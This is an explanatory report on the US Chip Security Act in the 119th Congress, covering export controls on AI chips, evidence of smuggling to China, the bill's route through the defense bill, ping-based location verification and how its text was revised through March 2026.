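# The Chip Security Act in the 119th Congress

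## Why Congress took up chip location, and how a bill like this becomes law

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the 119th United States Congress, would make the Department of Commerce require a way to check where advanced artificial-intelligence chips are after they leave the country. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version, S. 1705, on 8 May 2025, and a House version, H.R. 3447, followed on 15 May.

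As of 5 December 2026 the bill is not law, but it is closer than it has ever been. Its most likely route to passage is as part of the annual defense policy bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That report quotes Politico and does not list the bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a secondhand account that draws on Bloomberg, lists three, including the Chip Security Act. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations two days after Scott's endorsement, McGuire (2026) judged that Congress would probably pass three export-control measures before the end of the year.

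### Export controls, as far as the bill needs them

An export control is a rule against sending certain goods or know-how abroad without the government's permission. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs these controls for goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules, decides applications and investigates breaches.

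The permission is called a license. Whether a sale needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS sorts goods into numbered classes, and the bill uses those numbers to define which products it covers. These are 3A090 (advanced chips), 4A090 (computers that contain them) and a few related classes. An exporter applying for a license names the buyer, the end user, the destination and the purpose. If BIS approves, the license covers only that transaction.

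The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, as the 2018 statute defines them. If a company in California ships a rack of AI servers to a data center in Malaysia, that is an export. If the Malaysian owner later sends the rack to Shenzhen, that is a reexport, and American law still applies even though the rack was already abroad and no American may be involved. If the owner instead sells the rack to another firm in Malaysia, or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer. Such a transfer can change the servers' owner or use without moving them, so a chip's location is only part of the information BIS needs.

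### A destination on paper

The sponsors complained that all this happens at the start. A license states where a chip is supposed to go, but once the chip has arrived, BIS has few ways to find out whether it is still there. It can review exporters' records, follow up on tips, or carry out an end-use check, in which an official visits the buyer's premises to see whether the goods are there. Few officers make these visits, and they have to cover every kind of controlled item, from machine tools to aircraft parts. A visit also establishes only where a server was that day.

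The U.S. Senate bill opens with a statement of purpose, which has no legal force, saying that the country must protect exported chips from "diversion, theft, and other unauthorized use or exploitation". Diversion here means movement to a place or user that the export authorization does not allow. The statement adds that security mechanisms "may help" detect smuggling, which could allow the government to make export controls more flexible and more partner countries to receive larger and faster shipments. This shows that the sponsors meant to present location checks as a way to sell more chips abroad as well as to stop illicit shipments.

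Another gap was that many chips went abroad without a license. In practice, before November 2026, a seller could ship AI chips to a company in Singapore or Malaysia without asking BIS, unless the company had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under tighter rules. The Biden administration had written a much broader requirement, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but BIS never enforced it. In May 2025, the month both versions of the Chip Security Act appeared, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule.

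By McGuire's account, which draws on New York Times reporting, chip suppliers needed no license to sell to Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, because on paper it was Singaporean. Washington had tightened its rules in the autumn of 2023 to block chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly formed Singapore entity, and four days after that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers at that point and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It went on to sign up Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, as its anchor customer, raise billions of dollars in financing and buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has testified that he did not know at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

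The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since narrowed this gap by regulation. Its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires sellers to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, notes an exclusion for buyers with a US headquarters or US parent, provided the seller reports the transaction. The rule doesn't give BIS a way to locate a chip after delivery, so the case for the bill remains, and may be slightly stronger because there are now more licenses to check for compliance.

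### What was known in spring 2025

*DeepSeek Unmasked* did more than any other document that spring to bring chip smuggling to Congress's attention. The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party published it on 16 April 2025, about three weeks before Cotton introduced S. 1705. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released a model called R1 that came close to the best American models at what looked like a much lower cost, and people in Washington wanted to know what hardware the company had used. The committee concluded that DeepSeek appeared to rely on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips whose export to China was restricted.

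That figure needs careful handling, because it describes chips that were restricted in April 2025, which is a much larger set than chips that somebody smuggled. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, had published the best-known breakdown in January. It credited DeepSeek and its parent fund with access to roughly 60,000 Nvidia chips of four kinds:

| Chip | Estimated number | Position under US rules |
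|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Open to Chinese buyers until autumn 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Made for the Chinese market; lawful to sell there until autumn 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Made for the Chinese market; lawful to sell there until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Restricted before volume sales began |

By these numbers, about five in six of the chips could have reached China legally. The H20s made up half of the total, and the license requirement for them had begun only days before the committee published. The remaining sixth were H100s, which don't prove smuggling, because a Chinese company could then rent H100s in a foreign data center without breaking the rules. The count was also an outside estimate. DeepSeek reported in its technical paper on the model underlying R1 that it trained that model on 2,048 H800s, though a company with smuggled chips would have good reason not to list them.

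A court case in Singapore offered firmer evidence on a smaller scale. In February 2025 prosecutors there charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would end up with servers thought to contain restricted Nvidia chips. The case involved about $390 million. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and Singapore's home affairs minister told reporters that the government did not know for certain whether they had stayed there. The case supports the sponsors' argument because even a cooperative government with police powers and suspects in custody could not be sure where the servers had ended up.

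Nobody had a good estimate of how many AI chips were being smuggled into China. In June 2025, a month after the bill was introduced, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had been smuggled in during 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. Congress was therefore legislating against a problem whose size it did not know to within a factor of ten, though supporters could fairly answer that the bill was meant to reduce that uncertainty.

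Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in Taipei in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. He has since changed his position, telling Scott at a Senate Banking hearing on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The hearing did little to establish the scale of the smuggling. Senators asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire found the answers evasive.

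The dispute has also grown beyond the one the bill was written for. In his opening statement, reproduced in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the controls. A location check mainly addresses smuggling, though it could also detect an intermediary shipping servers on to China. It would not detect remote access, such as a Chinese developer renting time on chips in Johor, because those chips are at their declared locations.

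### Two routes to enactment

A bill can become law on its own. In the Senate, it gets two formal readings and is then referred to the committee with authority over its subject. S. 1705 went to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which for historical reasons handles export controls in the Senate. In the House, the Foreign Affairs Committee handles them. The committee may hold a hearing to take testimony. If the chair wants to go further, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to report the bill, which means sending it to the full chamber. No rule requires a chair to schedule a hearing or a markup, and most bills get no further than referral.

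Once a committee reports a bill, the bill needs floor time. House leaders can bring up a measure with broad support under a fast procedure that bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate can pass a bill in seconds if no senator objects. If one does, the leadership needs 60 votes to end debate and must spend days of floor time, which it will seldom do for a mid-sized bill on export controls. Both chambers must pass identical text before the bill goes to the president to sign or veto. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, but the full House has yet to vote on it, and the Senate Banking Committee has not held a markup.

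The other route is to put the text inside a larger bill that Congress is going to pass anyway, known as must-pass legislation. For national-security measures, this is usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets Pentagon policy and authorizes its spending each year. Faisal notes that Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, and Rehman (2026), in a lay reader's critique titled *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, writes that it "basically always gets passed". Few other policy bills pass so reliably. The Export Control Reform Act, the legal basis for the chip controls, became law in 2018 as part of that year's NDAA.

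The Armed Services Committee in each chamber writes its own version of the defense bill, and each chamber amends and votes on its own. Negotiators from both then settle a single final text, which goes back for a yes-or-no vote with little or no chance to change it. These negotiators decide whether a rider, a provision attached to the larger bill, stays in. They can add material that was in neither chamber's version and drop material that one chamber passed. The House passed its fiscal 2027 bill, H.R. 8800, by only 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The bill included the SAVE America Act, a measure on voter eligibility (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*). A final bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome objections, and a rider that one party strongly opposes makes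 those votes harder to get, so the negotiators have reason to leave it out.

They also normally want the consent of the committees whose subjects a rider touches. This gives the chairman of a banking committee a say over a defense bill, and it is why Scott's agreement mattered so much in December.

If the Chip Security Act became law as part of the NDAA, S. 1705 and H.R. 3447 would never pass under their own numbers, and a reader who looked them up in 2027 might think both had failed. The binding text would be the version the negotiators agreed on, which may match neither bill. Any deadline counted from enactment would run from the day the president signed the NDAA.

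The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not completed its passage by then expires, including a defense bill. Sponsors could reintroduce the Chip Security Act in the next Congress, but it would have new numbers and start again at committee referral, and the 2026 committee vote would not carry over.

### Chronology

- 16 April 2025: the House select committee on China publishes *DeepSeek Unmasked*.
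- 8 May 2025: Cotton introduces S. 1705, which goes to Senate Banking.
- 15 May 2025: H.R. 3447 appears in the House and goes to House Foreign Affairs.
- December 2025: the fiscal 2026 NDAA becomes law without the bill.
- 26 March 2026: House Foreign Affairs approves a rewritten text, 42–0.
- 4 June 2026: House Armed Services approves its fiscal 2027 NDAA, as recorded in Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026).
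- Mid-July 2026: lawmakers move to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the NDAA, and Beijing objects, as reported by Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.
- 22 July 2026: the House passes H.R. 8800, its version of the NDAA.
- 3 December 2026: Scott backs adding the chip bills to the final defense package.
- 3 January 2027: the 119th Congress ends, and unpassed bills die.

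## What the bill required when introduced in May 2025

The bill Cotton introduced is short, with every duty and power in a single section after the title, statement of purpose and definitions. Its official heading describes a bill to require the Secretary of Commerce to "issue standards" for chip security mechanisms, but no clause orders the Secretary to publish a standard. Instead, the Secretary would have to impose requirements on products, covering location within months and possibly other things within a few years. Commerce would make nearly all the technical choices.

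### Covered products

The bill uses BIS's export control classifications to define which products it covers, and sets no performance limits of its own. The Senate text covers chips in classifications 3A090 and 3A001.z, and computers and other products in 4A090 and 4A003.z. It also covers any classification that is "a successor or substantially similar" to these, so BIS could not narrow the law's coverage by renumbering its list.

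*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published that February, shows what 3A090 covered at the time. BIS scores a chip by "total processing performance", which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip falls in the top tier if it scores at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with high performance per square millimeter. A lower tier covers somewhat weaker chips. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of roughly 15,800.

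The introduced bill would not have required location verification on Nvidia's H20, the chip that made up half of SemiAnalysis's count of DeepSeek's hardware. The H20 scores just under 2,400 and isn't dense enough to qualify at that level, and BIS had restricted it in April 2025 by writing to Nvidia, without changing the class. The bill would have required verification on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that scores about 5,300, because BIS exempts chips not meant for data centers only if they score below 4,800. Class 3A090 also covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. The bill makes no exception for it, though a memory stack sold alone has no processor to answer a location query.

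In October 2023, BIS added ".z" paragraphs to nine classes to cover products that it lists for some other reason, such as encryption, but that are as powerful as a 3A090 chip or contain one (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The bill names two of the nine, and two more are for software. Whether the bill covered the other five, which are for hardware, would depend on how Commerce read "substantially similar".

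### Location verification within 180 days

Under the bill's main provision, the Secretary must, within 180 days of enactment, require every covered product to carry chip security mechanisms that implement location verification before anyone exports, reexports or transfers it. The mechanisms must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment".

That last phrase sets the test as of the day the president signs the bill, so Commerce could not use this clause to require a technique perfected later. Because new chip designs take years, a software or firmware update was the likely way to comply. The definition of a chip security mechanism is much wider, covering software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Even a tamper-evident seal would fit it, although a seal alone would not verify a location.

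The requirement also covers servers that never enter the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and sending a server from Taiwan to Malaysia counts as a reexport under the U.S. Code (2020).

### The duty to report

Also within 180 days, the Secretary must set a reporting requirement for anyone with "a license or other authorization" to export, reexport or transfer a covered product. They must promptly tell the head of BIS if they obtain credible information that the product is somewhere other than the place named in the application, that it has gone to a different user, or that somebody has tampered with it or tried to. Tampering includes attempts to disable or fool the location check.

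The bill requires a company to promptly report credible information it obtains, but does not require the company to look for such information. It does not define "promptly" or "credible information".

The reporting duty is also narrower than the location requirement, which applies whether or not a sale needs a license. A company that sold without a license would have no application to compare with the chip's real location, and probably no duty to report. This looked like a small gap when Cotton introduced the bill, because BIS's written rules called for a license to send top-tier chips anywhere in the world. Five days later, BIS announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained that requirement. Without it, sellers to a company like Megaspeed, which could buy chips without a license, would have had to ship chips with location verification but could have argued that the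 reporting duty did not apply to them.

### Further mechanisms

The Secretary has one year from enactment to assess whether chips should carry anything besides location verification. Additions could aim to improve compliance, reduce unauthorized use, identify smuggling intermediaries, or serve any other national-security or foreign-policy objective that the Secretary considers appropriate.

The assessment must cover ways to prevent tampering, as well as workload verification, which means checking what kind of computing a chip is doing, such as training a large AI model. It must also examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could mean slowing a smuggled chip down or switching it off remotely. The introduced text did not rule this out, but a later version did, as the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out in response to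 Nvidia's objection to "kill switches".

For each method, the Secretary must weigh the cost, any loss of performance and any new security weakness against the likely gain in compliance. Unusually, the Secretary must also estimate what it would cost an adversary to defeat the method at scale. This is a sensible test for an anti-smuggling measure, since a workaround that succeeds on one chip in a laboratory matters less than one that works cheaply on ten thousand.

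A report to Congress is due by the same one-year deadline. If the Secretary finds any further mechanism appropriate, Commerce must require it on covered products within two years of completing the assessment, or at most three years after enactment if the assessment is on time. In carrying out this stage, the Secretary must "prioritize confidentiality". The bill has no matching instruction for location data, which the government could be collecting much sooner.

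The Secretary must also report on newly developed mechanisms within two years of enactment and then annually for three years, for a total of four reports. Each report must include any recommendations for loosening export rules for chips with approved mechanisms. Making these recommendations is the only task the bill gives the Secretary toward the easier exports promised in its statement of purpose.

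### The two texts, and what the Secretary could decline to do

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, a week after Cotton introduced the Senate bill. The copy in the online archive AGORA, *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), matches the Senate text except on one point. The Senate bill has Commerce work "in coordination with the Secretary of Defense" on the one-year assessment, the report about it and the later yearly assessments, while the House bill omits those words in all three places. Neither version gives the Pentagon a role in the first location requirement, and both send the reports to Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, not to the armed services committees.

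The texts agree on what the Secretary "shall" do and what the Secretary "may" do:

| Action by the Secretary | Wording | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Require location verification on covered products | Shall | 180 days after enactment |
| Require license holders to report wrong locations, wrong users and tampering | Shall | 180 days after enactment |
| Assess further mechanisms and report to Congress | Shall | 1 year after enactment |
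| Require further mechanisms | Shall, if the Secretary finds any appropriate | 2 years after the assessment |
| Report on new mechanisms | Shall | 2 years after enactment, then yearly for 3 years |
| Verify who owns an exported product and where it is | May | None |
| Keep a record of each product's location and current user | May | None |
| Make license holders supply information for that record | May | None |

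The bill would have required the Secretary of Commerce to ensure that chips could show their location, but not to check where any of them were. A Commerce Department that disliked the law could have met every deadline without keeping any records.

### What the text left open

As introduced, the bill did not specify how precisely a chip's location had to be verified. "Location" could mean a country, a city or a building, and these need very different systems. The bill also did not say how often to check, so a single check at installation and a check every hour would both have been possible. It did not settle who would run the checks, who would pay for them, or what should happen when a chip stopped responding. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a technical paper from May 2025, describes two designs, and the introduced text would have allowed both. In one,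 an outside authority determines a chip's location and decides what to do. In the other, the chip determines its own location and restricts itself.

The bill contains no penalties. The 2018 statute penalizes breaches of the rules BIS issues under it, so Commerce would probably have written the new requirements into those rules. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that, under existing law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they know that the reseller means to divert them. Warning signs in a sale create a duty to inquire, and a company may not deliberately keep itself ignorant. Location data could make this standard easier to enforce, since a seller who regularly received suspicious readings would find it difficult to plead ignorance. Foreign resellers are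 also liable. BIS can fine them on its own authority, but a criminal case requires an indictment and, usually, an extradition.

The bill mostly does not cover chips already abroad. The requirement takes effect when a product is moved to another country or transferred to someone else, so servers installed in Malaysia before the deadline could run there indefinitely without a location check. If the owner later sent them to another country or sold them within Malaysia, they would need the mechanism first. The bill does not specify who would install it on a secondhand server.

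### Locating a chip by signal delay

The bill names no method for verifying a chip's location, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* note. GPS is poorly suited to the task because satellite signals often fail to get through data center walls and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites researchers who faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and recommends timing a signal instead.

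A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature establishes which chip replied, and the round-trip time limits how far away that chip can be. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second. Multiplying that speed by the round-trip time and dividing by two gives the chip's maximum distance from the server. For example, if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 km away.

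Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia, but might be in Beijing, about 4,500 km away. A reply from Beijing would take at least 45 ms, so any faster reply rules Beijing out. Ruling out all of China is harder because a reply from the island province of Hainan, only about 2,000 km from Singapore, could take as little as 20 ms.

| Round trip to Singapore | Greatest possible distance | What follows |
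|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | The chip is in or near Singapore, as it should be |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | The chip is not in Hainan or mainland China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | The chip is not in Beijing, but could be in southern China |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | The chip could be in Beijing, or in Johor on a slow connection |

A fast reply is good evidence of where a chip is, but a slow one shows almost nothing, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS gives an example that uses real network measurements and a landmark in Osaka. Signals from Tokyo took 4.665 ms one way, so the sender had to be within 933 km of the landmark and therefore outside China. Signals from Shanghai took 24.24 ms, which allows for a distance of up to 4,848 km, more than three times the true distance. The Shanghai result is a reason to investigate, but it can't show that a chip is in China.

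The method is more precise when the reference points are closer to the chip. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested it on rented machines. For a machine in Sofia, the nearest of 30 distant reference points gave a circle with a radius of 3,168 km, and the test could not exclude Reykjavik. With 168 reference points around the world, some of them nearby, they placed a newer Nvidia chip within 44 km of its claimed data center. They had to discard a further point because its registered position was wrong, which made its reply seem impossibly fast. A requirement to verify the country might therefore need only a few dozen well-placed servers, but this method might not be able to verify the building.

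Someone hiding a chip can interfere with the location check in several ways, the easiest of which is to delay the chip's reply. A delay cannot make a distant chip look near, but it can make the chip's position too uncertain for the check to be useful. IAPS proposes a fixed time limit, with any chip that takes longer counted as unverified, whatever the reason. Honest owners with poor connections would also fail the check, and someone would have to investigate each failure.

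A private fiber line avoids the detours and queues of the public internet. It would defeat a system that judged distance by ordinary internet speeds, but not one that used the speed of light in fiber, which is the same in a private cable. A radio or laser link through the air could be faster than fiber. At the full speed of light, the round trip to Singapore falls to 30 ms from Beijing and about 13 ms from Hainan. To guard against this, an operator could set the limit by the speed of light in a vacuum, but IAPS found that perhaps more than half of properly located chips might then fail the check.

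Relaying works only if something near the landmark can answer in the chip's place. If a computer in Johor forwards the message to Beijing and waits for the signed reply, the trip still takes 45 ms. Inferring the chip's location therefore depends on the key staying secret. If a smuggler extracts the key and copies it to a decoy in Johor, the decoy replies in 2 ms while the real chip works in Beijing, so the chip appears to be near the landmark.

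Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, take this risk seriously because Nvidia did not design its key storage to withstand an expert with the chip in a laboratory. They propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences that affect how it runs a test program. In a trial with 24 chips, they matched a single reading to the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a signal's round trip between Singapore and Beijing takes under 2 percent of that. A smuggler who ran the test program slightly faster than expected could therefore hide the signal's entire travel time.

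Avellar and Grunewald estimate that doing this for every exported chip would cost under $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. They also report that a rudimentary version has run on Nvidia's H100, but whether the method was ready to be required by law became one of the main disputes over the bill.

### One shipment under the introduced text

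If the introduced text had become law and Commerce had met each deadline on the last possible day, the location requirement would not yet have existed on day 150. A California company licensed to send two batches of AI servers to a data center in Johor could have shipped the first batch that day without meeting it.

The second batch leaves on day 200, and each chip in it now needs a location verification mechanism. The mechanism does nothing during the weeks that the crates are at sea or in a warehouse, because a delay check works only on a chip that is powered up and connected, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. A thief who diverted the crates at the port would set off no alarm. The first sign of trouble would be servers that never came online, and the bill attaches no consequence to that.

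Suppose the chips arrive and the operator switches them on on day 240. They respond to a landmark server in Singapore within 2 ms, which indicates that they are nearby. The bill let the Commerce Department decide how soon their location must be checked again.

On day 400 the replies start to take 60 ms. The servers may be in China, or a damaged cable may have forced the traffic onto a longer route. If the California company sees the readings, it must decide whether they amount to credible information and, if they do, promptly tell BIS. If BIS or a contractor runs the landmarks, the company may never see the readings and would have nothing to report.

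BIS may then investigate and may send an officer to Johor, but the officer can be misled. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, prosecutors allege that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro helped to stage dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers after the real equipment had gone to China. A dummy cannot sign a message with the missing chip's key, so an officer who asked for a signed reply on the spot would be much harder to fool.

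Now suppose that the servers stayed in Johor but the operator sold them to another firm in the same building. The replies would still take 2 ms, so the location check could not detect the sale, which is an in-country transfer and may need permission. The California company would have to report the new user only if it found out. If Commerce had used its optional power to keep a record of users, that record would be out of date until someone corrected it.

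The assessment of further mechanisms is due on day 365, and any the Secretary adopts become mandatory by the end of the third year. They would apply to the company's next shipment. The first two batches would not need them unless the servers moved to another country, changed hands, or were put to a different use after that date.

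## How the text was rewritten between July 2025 and March 2026

A draft replacement text, which Congress calls a substitute, is dated 15 July 2025, two months after Huizenga introduced the House bill. It marks its deletions and insertions against the wording that the Senate and House bills shared. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee adopted a later substitute, which kept most of the July changes but rewrote the main requirement, removing the words "location verification".

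Rehman quotes the central passages of the March text. The Congressional Budget Office's official cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), describes other parts of it, as does *Action Alert* (2026), an appeal for yes votes that the advocacy group FDD Action issued the day before the committee met.

| | Introduced, May 2025 | Draft, July 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
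| First requirement due | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What chips must have | "Outfitted with" mechanisms that implement location verification | "Secured by" mechanisms that implement location verification | "Secured by" a mechanism that enables reliable verification of illegal diversion |
| Mechanisms listed | None | On-site audits, certification by a US-headquartered operator, ping-based checks, other methods | On-site audits, attestations, ping-based checks, other methods |
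| Products | Everything in the named export classes | Only products marketed for AI data centers | Exports for non-AI uses left out |
| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information of a wrong place, wrong user or tampering | The same | A mechanism's failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern |
| Study of further mechanisms due | One year | Two years | Two years |
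| Requiring further mechanisms | Shall, if appropriate | Shall, if appropriate | May |
| Interference with how chips work | Commerce must study ways to modify illicit chips | Study deleted; bill not to be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing | Bill not to be read as requiring anything that affects function |
| Foreign competition | Nothing | Yearly assessment, with a power to waive the requirements | Yearly assessment |
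| Penalties | None | None | BIS can enforce the security requirements |

### Audits, certificates and pings

The July draft gave Commerce a year to impose the first requirement, about twice as long as before. The introduced bill had also required exported chips to be "outfitted with" security mechanisms, which suggests something installed in the chip or the server. The July draft changed this to "secured by", which can include visits from an inspector who installs nothing.

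The drafters then listed what would count as a mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic certification, by a company with US headquarters or its subsidiary, that it can account for all the chips
- ping-based location verification, which times a chip's reply to a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can establish location "with significant confidence".

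To use the certification option, a company must be American, and the Secretary must determine that it can verifiably certify its continuous and secure control of the chips.

These options suit different owners. An American cloud company that runs its own data center in Johor could certify its chips without touching them. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill* cited two people with direct knowledge as saying that Google already tracked the location of AI chips across its data centers for security reasons. Such a company could certify using records it already keeps. A Malaysian company in Johor could not certify, so it would need audits or pings. Megaspeed, which was nominally Singaporean, would have needed them too.

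Some operators keep their servers off the internet for security, so their chips cannot answer a landmark server. The CAIS Action Fund defends the audit option for this reason. It's a good reason to allow audits at offline sites, but a weaker one for letting connected data centers choose them, which the draft also does.

In the July list, only the catch-all option included a standard of confidence. The list did not specify how thorough an audit had to be, how often a company had to certify, or how precisely a ping had to locate a chip. All four options still fell under the main requirement that mechanisms "implement location verification", which an audit can do, at least for the day of the visit.

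By the end of August the wording was even weaker. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which recast the July text as an amendment to the defense bill, called for a mechanism that "permits" location verification, a requirement that could be met even if nobody ever checked a chip's location. The August version was unfinished and still contained drafters' queries in brackets, including one about the optional database of chips and their users: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

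### Which chips and which companies

The introduced bill covered gaming cards as powerful as Nvidia's RTX 4090 because it took its scope from BIS's export classifications. The July draft addressed this by authorizing the Secretary to limit the definition of a covered product to those "marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use", and by stating that the bill should not be read to require mechanisms on anything else.

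The test depends on how the seller markets the chip, not on how the buyer uses it. A gaming card would no longer be covered, even if a buyer put ten thousand of them in a data center. High-bandwidth memory, which the introduced bill covered without comment and perhaps by accident, might still be covered because its makers market it for AI data centers. FDD Action describes the March limit differently, as excluding chips exported for non-AI uses. If Commerce applied it that way, an exporter would have to know the buyer's purpose, which is harder to establish than how the chip is marketed.

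The July draft also exempted companies that only fabricate chips. Nvidia would have duties under the bill, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's processors to Nvidia's designs, would not. A company that both designs and fabricates its chips would also be covered. The exemption makes sense if the mechanism is firmware, because the designer writes the firmware without the manufacturer's input.

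### What the July drafters removed

The July text dropped the two most intrusive ideas that the introduced bill had ordered Commerce to study: workload verification and ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. It kept the study of tamper-proofing and a catch-all for any other method the Secretary considers appropriate, so Commerce could still study either idea but would no longer have to. Neither idea has come back, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June 2026 revision that reuses much of the March wording, also omits both.

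The July draft also narrowed the purpose of the study to detecting diversion. Under the introduced bill, Commerce would have looked for ways to prevent and detect "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. Dropping workload verification made the bill less intrusive for customers, but it also removed the bill's only real connection to remote access, since verification might have caught some remote use that a location check can't.

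The draft replaced some of this with incentives. If the Secretary identified an improved mechanism, Commerce would develop incentives for the industry to adopt it, possibly including faster processing of license applications. The draft still said that the Secretary "shall" require any improvement found appropriate within two years of the study. Faster licensing helps only sellers who need a license, so BIS's November 2026 rule, which required licenses for more destinations, has probably made the incentive more attractive than when it was drafted.

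The July draft extended the deadline for the study from one year to two but mistakenly left the report on the results due after one year. Read literally, the draft would have required Commerce to report the results a year before the study was due. The August version repeats the error.

### Kill switches, geofencing and hardware

Under a new clause at the end of the July draft, nothing in the bill may be interpreted as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing makes a chip stop working, or work less well, outside an approved area. Nor may the bill be interpreted as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms that would undermine a chip's cybersecurity, or to require hardware-based location verification.

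Supporters have described this as a prohibition. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also defends the audit option, states in its rebuttal of common objections, *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also interprets a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable chips without due process.

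The July wording establishes only that the bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch. It doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring one under some other power, and the 2018 export-control statute gives the department broad powers. If Nvidia is worried that this bill would impose a kill switch, the clause is enough, but it is right to want a real ban if it is worried about what a future Secretary might do.

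The July drafters' limit on hardware made the first requirement easier to meet, but it also made the requirement's best-known weakness harder to fix, a drawback that neither side mentions much. Ping checks are vulnerable to the theft of a chip's signing key, the risk that concerned Tee and Happel. Storing the key more securely would require a hardware change in a later generation of chips, which Commerce would struggle to order under a bill that disclaims any hardware mandate for location verification.

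### The competitiveness waiver

Perhaps the most consequential addition in July would require the Secretary to assess every year how foreign AI chips compare with American ones. This requirement doesn't concern chips' locations, but the fear behind it is that buyers who dislike being tracked will turn to Huawei, the Chinese company whose AI chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's.

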